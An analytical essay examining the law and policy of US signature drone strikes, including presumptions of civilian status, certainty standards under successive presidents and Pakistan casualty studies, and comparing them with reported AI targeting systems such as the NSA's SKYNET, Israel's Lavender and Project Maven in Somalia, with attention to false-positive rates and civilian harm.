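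The Pentagon's first department-wide law-of-war manual, published in June 2015, rejected the presumption of civilian status. The manual warned that the presumption might require "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war", in a passage quoted in The Intercept's *American Drone Assassinations May Violate International Law, Experts Say* (2015). It also expressed concern that fighters would exploit the presumption by hiding among civilians. The manual still prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations", and an attack on a man solely because of his age and location would have been hard to reconcile with that rule.

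In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position. Under the revised section 5.4.3.2, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. A footnote adds that the presumption does not require courtroom rules of evidence in combat. The Pentagon said in its announcement that the law still allowed commanders to act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. The announcement is still on its website, and there is no public sign that it has withdrawn the new text.

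Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at the US Military Academy, argue in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) that the revision goes too far because it requires more of American troops than the protocol requires of its parties. The diplomats who drafted Article 50 deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered", and the article applies only in case of doubt. Parties to the protocol have narrowed the rule further. Britain limits it to "substantial doubt", and under Norway's manual, the doubt is weighed against the consequences of not attacking. The American text, by contrast, makes protection the starting point in every case.

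The revision may still change little for signature strikes. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, thinks the revision significantly changes the department's reading of the law but leaves confusion about how to apply it. The presumption that a person is protected no longer applies once information "indicates" that he is a target, and in a signature strike the observed behaviour is that information. A commander who knows only a man's age must now treat him as protected, but if the commander has also seen him load crates into a truck, the commander must still answer Heller's two questions. The manual is also guidance for the Pentagon, whereas the CIA conducted the strikes in Pakistan.

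### How certain an attacker must be

No treaty specifies how sure an attacker must be that a person is a lawful target. If analysts were 80% sure about each of ten men and their estimates were accurate, attacking all ten would kill two civilians on average. The law of war relies on phrases such as "reasonable grounds to believe" rather than a percentage, and a rule like Norway's lets the required certainty vary with the urgency of the attack.

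Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* distinguishes certainty that the target is lawful from certainty about how many bystanders the attack will kill. An attacker has to judge both. The law of war allows an attack on a lawful target even if it is expected to kill bystanders, provided their deaths would not be excessive compared with the military gain, so a policy that allows no expected civilian deaths is stricter than the law.

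Obama adopted such a policy for strikes outside areas of active hostilities in May 2013. The guidance, which Siemion (2017) introduces in *Presidential Policy Guidance*, required near certainty that a lawful target was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt. Capture had to be infeasible, and the target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". The guidance told agencies to use all reasonably available resources to identify the target, but it did not ban attacks on unidentified ones. Its examples of targets other than named leaders were objects, such as car bombs and explosives stores. It defined a non-combatant as someone the law does not allow an attacker to target, so the strictness of the standard still depended on how officials classified unknown men.

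The guidance also let the president approve strikes that did not meet its standards in "extraordinary cases", and in 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that a classified annex exempted the CIA in Pakistan from the imminent-threat rule. Chesney (2015), in *Waiving the "Imminent Threat" Test for CIA Drone Strikes in Pakistan?*, wrote that the CIA still needed near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Chesney suspected that the exemption's real purpose was to let the CIA attack people who threatened Afghans or other allies rather than Americans. Just Security's *CIA Exemption from President’s Restrictions on Drone Strikes in Pakistan* notes that the agency had apparently wanted a broader exemption, and questions whether the guidance applied everywhere along the Afghan border.

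### Civilian deaths in Pakistan under the stricter standard

Reported civilian deaths in Pakistan almost stopped after Obama's speech announcing the standard, though most of the decline had come earlier. Owen Bennett-Jones, writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reported its figures of 416 to 953 civilians killed in 371 strikes before the speech and zero to six in the next 42.

In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) tried to measure how much of the decline was due to the standard. They added up the midpoints of the Bureau's casualty ranges by month and dated the policy's start to July 2011, almost two years before the speech. Former officials had told them that the stricter rules began in 2011, and a statistical search for a break in the casualty figures pointed to that July.

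The study uses regression discontinuity in time, which fits one trend to the months before the cut-off and another to the months after it. In its simplest form, the model is y = α + βC + f(t) + ε, where y is the number of civilian deaths in a month, α is a constant, C is 0 before the cut-off and 1 after it, f(t) is the trend over time and ε is random variation. β is the sudden change at the cut-off, which the study attributes to the policy.

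The study's main estimate is about 12 fewer civilian deaths a month, or two fewer per strike. In the data, an average strike killed 2.3 civilians before July 2011 and 0.5 afterwards. Civilians fell from 27% of the dead to 9%, so fewer strikes cannot explain the whole decline. Based on a simulation, the policy prevented an estimated 320 civilian deaths. The numbers of strikes and combatant deaths did not jump significantly at the cut-off, as one would expect if the policy mainly made each strike safer for civilians.

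The evidence that the standard caused the decline is much weaker than the evidence that deaths fell. Raman and his co-authors chose the cut-off partly because deaths dropped there, then measured the drop at that same point, which makes a large effect easier to find. With their more cautious error calculation, none of the main estimates is significant at the 5% level. Widening the window to four years on each side reduces the estimated effect to about one death per strike. They found no significant jump when they analysed individual strikes instead of monthly totals. The text also reports 351 strikes, but the monthly table adds up to 430.

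The study has no comparison country, so it cannot separate the policy's effect from that of other changes around the same time. The United States was also buying better drones, training more operators and hiring more analysts, as War on the Rocks describes. Militants may have changed their habits too. The measure of "precision" counts everyone not reported as a civilian as an intended target, including unknown men whom the press habitually labels militants on officials' word.

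The stricter standard probably saved lives, since it gave officials a reason to cancel strikes that earlier rules would have allowed, but the number is uncertain. Lushenko goes further in *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes* and denies any trade-off between protecting civilians and security. The Pakistan study cannot support that claim because it did not measure how cancelling strikes affected security.

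### How later presidents changed the standard

In 2017 Trump replaced Obama's guidance with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). The new rules still required near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed, but they required only that the group, rather than the individual, pose a threat. Agencies no longer had to distinguish between named leaders and other targets when they proposed operations. The required confidence that the target was present reportedly fell to "reasonable certainty" (Human Rights Watch, 2017).

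The rules also allowed variations. A report quoted by Common Dreams (2021) described an exception that kept near certainty for women and children but required only "reasonable certainty" that civilian men would not be harmed. This is better evidence that a man's sex and age affected decisions before a strike than the 2012 counting rule is. The exception let attackers take a greater risk of killing civilian men, though it did not treat them as combatants. The order for the boat strikes since 2025 makes a similar distinction between adult males and everyone else.

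Joe Biden restored the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm any non-combatant. The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* also required a special exception from the president for a strike on anyone other than an identified, approved individual, though he could grant one in advance for a whole country. Signature strikes therefore remained possible but were no longer routine under the rules. In his second term, Trump loosened the rules again and widened the range of people the military could target. A senior defence official quoted in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* said this could weaken armed groups faster but increased the risk of mistakes and civilian deaths.

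### Whether the strikes set a legal precedent

One state's military operations can contribute to customary international law, but only as part of a widespread and consistent practice that states follow because they believe the law requires or permits it. Such operations do not bind other states in the way that a precedent, an earlier court decision, can bind later courts in the American and English systems.

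Secret strikes are a poor basis for customary law. Other governments knew that the United States was killing people in Pakistan, but they did not know which signatures it used or why its lawyers thought them sufficient, so they could hardly accept or reject its legal rule. Nasu and Watts point out in Articles of War that custom on targeting is hard to prove even in ordinary wars, because states rarely disclose how they choose targets or their legal reasons for doing so.

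The counting rule is even weaker evidence of customary law, because no official publicly defended it as a legal rule and the White House disowned its broadest version. The near-certainty standard is also weak evidence, because the government presented it as a policy that went beyond what the law required, and a state does not acknowledge a legal duty by choosing to show restraint.

The US government's public legal claims carry more weight because other states can cite or contest them. The Obama administration argued openly that it was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda that extended beyond recognised battlefields, and it set out its legal position in the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2016). The 2023 manual is now the clearest public American statement of a legal duty towards people whose status is unknown. It requires commanders to presume that such people are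 protected.

A government that wants to copy the strikes can still point to them as a political example, whether or not they changed the law. According to Siemion, the Obama administration worried about the precedent it was leaving to other countries and to later presidents. The Trump administration also acknowledged in its 2017 rules that American conduct "sets an example for other nations' use of force".

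## What the comparison with AI targeting shows

Critics of military AI cite signature strikes in support of several claims, some better documented than others. In April 2024, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called the Israeli targeting tool Lavender "an AI for Signature Strikes" in *Kill Lists In The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a post in the newsletter Forever Wars. His point was that software can repeat the CIA's inference from behaviour to membership of a militant group across a whole population, using whatever loose definition of a militant its operators give it. Press reports about Lavender describe both the inference and its scale, but the Israeli military disputes those reports.

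Another worry concerns the data used to train targeting software. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* warns that AI trained on the campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen "could repeat these excesses". This is a reasonable conjecture. If a military trained software on records that counted unidentified men as combatants by default, the software could learn to treat being a man in a certain district as a sign of being a combatant, and testing it against the same records would not reveal the mistake. The article also asserts that the confusion of civilians with combatants "has been encoded into targeting AI", but it names no system or dataset in which this happened.

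There is no public evidence that any military has trained targeting software on the outcomes of those strikes. The nearest documented case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone video and other data. Its models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). Software can learn from footage what a truck looks like from above, but it could learn who is a militant only if somebody had labelled the people in the footage.

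The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms* went further and described signature strikes as an early form of AI targeting. It said that a human fired the missiles but "almost certainly did so on the software's recommendation". The article inferred this because the United States had few informants in Yemen and so depended on intercepted signals. That dependence makes it likely that software sorted the data, but not that it recommended the targets.

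A looser claim is that weak standards became a habit. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), by the law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, argues that AI is widening the range of people whom armed forces treat as targets, through behavioural patterns and "probabilistic risk assessments". They do not mention signature strikes, but they see the attacks on alleged drug traffickers as part of the same turn to war. The habit is partly documented, since military briefers were still using the phrase "target signature" in 2025. But the US government also tightened its strike policy in 2013 and its law-of-war manual in 2023. The idea that AI systems inherited the looser standards is conjecture.

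### SKYNET

The best evidence of machine scoring during the drone campaign in Pakistan is a set of slides dated 5 June 2012 from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The Intercept published them as *SKYNET* (2015). The slides describe an attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers from phone metadata, which covers where a phone goes and whom it contacts but not what anyone says.

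The NSA started with seven phones it linked to known couriers. It wanted to find other phones that "behave similarly" among about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. To test its software, it hid one courier's phone at a time, trained the software on the other six and a random sample of 100,000 identifiers, and checked whether the software could pick out the hidden one. It assumed the random identifiers belonged to innocent people.

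With the threshold set to catch half of the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. This is the false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that a test marks as guilty. The rate fell to 0.008% after the NSA added more examples, taken from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". Applied to all 55 million identifiers, the two rates give:

- 55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000 wrongly flagged
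- 55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400 wrongly flagged

Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) described the larger figure as a number of people, but the slides count phone identifiers. One person may use several SIM cards or share a phone with family.

The share of flagged phones that belonged to couriers depends on how many couriers there were. When the people sought are very rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce a list made up mostly of mistakes. Suppose couriers used 1,000 of the phones, of which the software would catch 500. At the higher error rate, it would flag 99,500 phones in all, and about one in 200 would be a courier's. At the lower rate, it would flag 4,900, and about one in ten would be a courier's.

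The NSA may never have used such a list. Its slides focus on the 100 and 500 highest-scoring phones, where errors should be less common. With the extra training examples, six of the top 100 were phones the agency was already monitoring, 46 times as many as chance would produce. The slides do not show who owned the other 94.

The Intercept (2015) reported on a slide that labels Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, a member of al-Qaeda and gives his number on a terrorism watch list. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and a reporter who travels to meet militants may leave phone records much like a courier's.

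The slides do not show that a score ever led to a strike. They call the findings "preliminary" and say "much remains" to be done. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* called it unlikely that SKYNET chose targets by itself and more likely that people used such analysis as one of several sources. A companion set of slides in the ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) lists "analytic triage" after the automated analysis, which suggests that analysts reviewed the results. The Just Security article still raised the concern that metadata would encourage officials to judge people by whom they knew instead of by what they did.

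### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, described a system much closer to the act of killing. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the army had used it in Gaza to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned the characteristics of known members and scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point.

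The characteristics reportedly included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Changing address is a particularly weak sign in a war that forces people from their homes. Meyer (2024) reports in the Fortune article *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* that the training data also included some civil defence workers.

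Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which relies on Abraham's reporting, states that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name and in many cases confirmed only that the target was male. They assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake because the armed groups had no known female operatives. This check could therefore remove women from the list but not civilian men.

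The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, in a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). It has also argued that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which people verify targets as they would without the software. The IDF (2024) keeps a longer defence of its data tools on its website, last updated in October 2026. The dispute remains unresolved because Abraham's sources are anonymous and outsiders have no access to the software.

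### What 90% accuracy means

Abraham's sources said that Lavender was 90% accurate. According to Ynetnews, the intelligence unit got this figure by checking a random sample of the software's predictions. The figure therefore describes the people on the list, about one in ten of whom was not a militant, or about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000.

A false-positive rate of 10% would mean that the software had wrongly flagged one in ten of Gaza's civilians, or well over 200,000 people, several times as many as were on the whole list. The reported figures imply a rate of 0.16%, or 3,700 people wrongly flagged out of about 2.3 million.

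| | SKYNET at its higher error rate | Lavender as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | 55 million phone identifiers | About 2.3 million people |
| Wrongly flagged | 99,000 | 3,700 |
| False-positive rate | 0.18% | About 0.16% |
| Share of the flagged who were wrongly flagged | 99.5%, if couriers used 1,000 phones | 10% |

The two false-positive rates are almost the same, but the resulting lists are very different because militants were far more common in Gaza than al-Qaeda couriers were in Pakistan. A percentage is useless for judging a targeting system unless readers know what it is a percentage of.

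The 90% figure also depends on how the unit decided that a sampled person was a militant, which is unclear from the reports. If the unit looked at the same phone data as the software, it would have repeated some of the same mistakes. The figure is also an average, and people who barely passed the threshold were probably civilians more often than those with the highest scores.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

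Signature strikes and Lavender, as reported, both rely on what Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) calls proxy features. A proxy tends to accompany something that makes a person a lawful target, but does not make them one itself. Changing phones, for example, is a proxy for belonging to an armed group. Some of the American signatures, such as transporting weapons, were more than proxies, so the analogy fits strikes based on "consorting with known militants" much better than it fits a strike on a man assembling a car bomb.

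The Lavender check and the American treatment of military-age males both used sex as evidence of whether someone was a fighter. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a person with nine suspicious features has a 90% chance of being a target, but the chance drops to 0.1% if the person is a woman. When an armed group has almost no women, being female can be strong evidence that someone is not one of its fighters, but being male is only weak evidence that someone is. Both practices seem to have relied too heavily on this weak evidence.

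The thresholds are also unclear in both cases. The CIA never disclosed how many signatures justified a strike, and the Israeli military disputes that Lavender scored people at all.

The analogy with signature strikes fails on the identity of the targets, because Lavender reportedly scored individual residents and a second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed person arrived home. Ackerman wrote that the people Lavender selected were not necessarily known to those targeting them, but the attacks were personality strikes in form. As in the Takhar strike of 2010, each targeted a named person on the basis of a pattern in data.

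Working from a list also adds a chance of error. A drone crew watching an unknown man has to decide only whether he is a fighter, but an army with a list must also be right that the man in the house is the man on the list. If each judgement were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, both would be right only 81% of the time.

Software has an advantage over the CIA's reported method because a military can record the threshold it used, rerun the same software on old cases and measure how many errors a different threshold would have produced. Nobody can do this with an analyst's sense that some men looked like a training camp. But measuring errors requires someone to keep the records and find out who the dead were, instead of counting unidentified men as combatants by default.

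### Precautions or a moratorium

Wolf sees no intrinsic reason for software to make more mistakes than people. He argues that the law requires precautions at every stage: deciding which groups are lawful targets, choosing a method for recognising their members, choosing the features, classifying each person, and then identifying and locating that person. An early precaution is to measure how often the chosen features lead to mistakes. Without this figure, a commander cannot tell whether an additional check would save many lives or few.

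The law requires only feasible precautions, which Wolf interprets as those whose benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. In one of his examples, software flags only people who show every suspicious feature. One in 100 of the people it flags is a civilian, but it misses half of the fighters. A lower threshold would flag more fighters but also more civilians, and commanders would have to weigh one against the other.

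Human Rights Watch is much less willing to leave this to commanders. In a June 2026 briefing for talks at the United Nations, it called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards. It argues that militaries are fielding AI faster than they can test it, that AI-assisted attacks happen too fast for adequate precautions, and that people defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong. It also objects to militaries treating "probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment".

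The last objection is only partly convincing, because all targeting involves probability, even when the enemy wears a uniform. But a score can at most help to show that a person fits a description, which leaves open Heller's other question of whether fitting that description makes the person a lawful target.

The argument about speed is stronger. According to Human Rights Watch, a military that chooses a fast method cannot use lack of time to excuse skipping checks. This is compatible with Wolf's approach, which requires precautions when choosing a method, and the right precaution may be to choose a slower one. But speed alone does not prove that checks were missing. Responsible Statecraft claims that people cannot verify enough targets for the 1,000 strikes US forces carried out in Iran in one day in 2026, but that depends on how many people were checking and how long before the attack they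 started.

Software might also reduce mistakes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts combine intelligence and decide "with much higher accuracy", but found no sign of a process for correcting Lavender during its use. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) reviewed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify errors that AI might help prevent. In one incident, a pilot linked a threat report to the wrong place and attacked civilians and friendly forces. Warning of such a mix-up is a very different task from proposing people to kill. Just Security observed in 2016 that agencies spent far more on finding targets than on verifying who was a civilian.

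### Project Maven in Somalia

The most direct attempt to test the effect of AI on civilian deaths is Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), which The Intercept and Airwars published in November 2026. It compares strikes in Somalia that Airwars attributes to the United States in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results:

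| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. The minimum toll rose from 0.39 to 0.52 civilian deaths per strike. At the earlier rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

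Maven may have contributed to both changes. It was meant to find more targets faster, and its first models were unreliable. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, they detected objects in unfamiliar terrain with less than 30% accuracy, though that figure is not specific to Somalia.

But the rules had also changed shortly before Maven arrived. President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where the requirement of near certainty no longer applied. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes. The data show more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, as would be expected from looser rules alone. Because the rules and the software changed in Somalia at almost the same time, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

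A list of the strikes that used Maven would help, but the Pentagon classifies that information, and its casualty figures are no substitute. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia.

Shabibi's conclusion is more cautious than his headline. He found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and he named the change in rules as a contributing factor. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians", but the Somalia data do not support that claim either.

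One strike in Syria shows more clearly how software can contribute to an attack on unidentified people. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. In Shabibi's account, a human rather than the software decided to attack the vehicle.

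Even the military may not know which strikes involved AI. Weeks after air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior US official said AI had helped to identify the targets. US Central Command later said it "did not know" whether it had, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). The article identified a 20-year-old student among the dead.

The same uncertainty surrounds the American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 175 people according to *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (Baker, 2026). Baker argues that chatbots had nothing to do with the targeting and blames choices that people made over many years. According to TechFinitive's *Is the military’s use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*, Democrats in Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a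 human had verified it. They also asked when in the process people reviewed the software's output.
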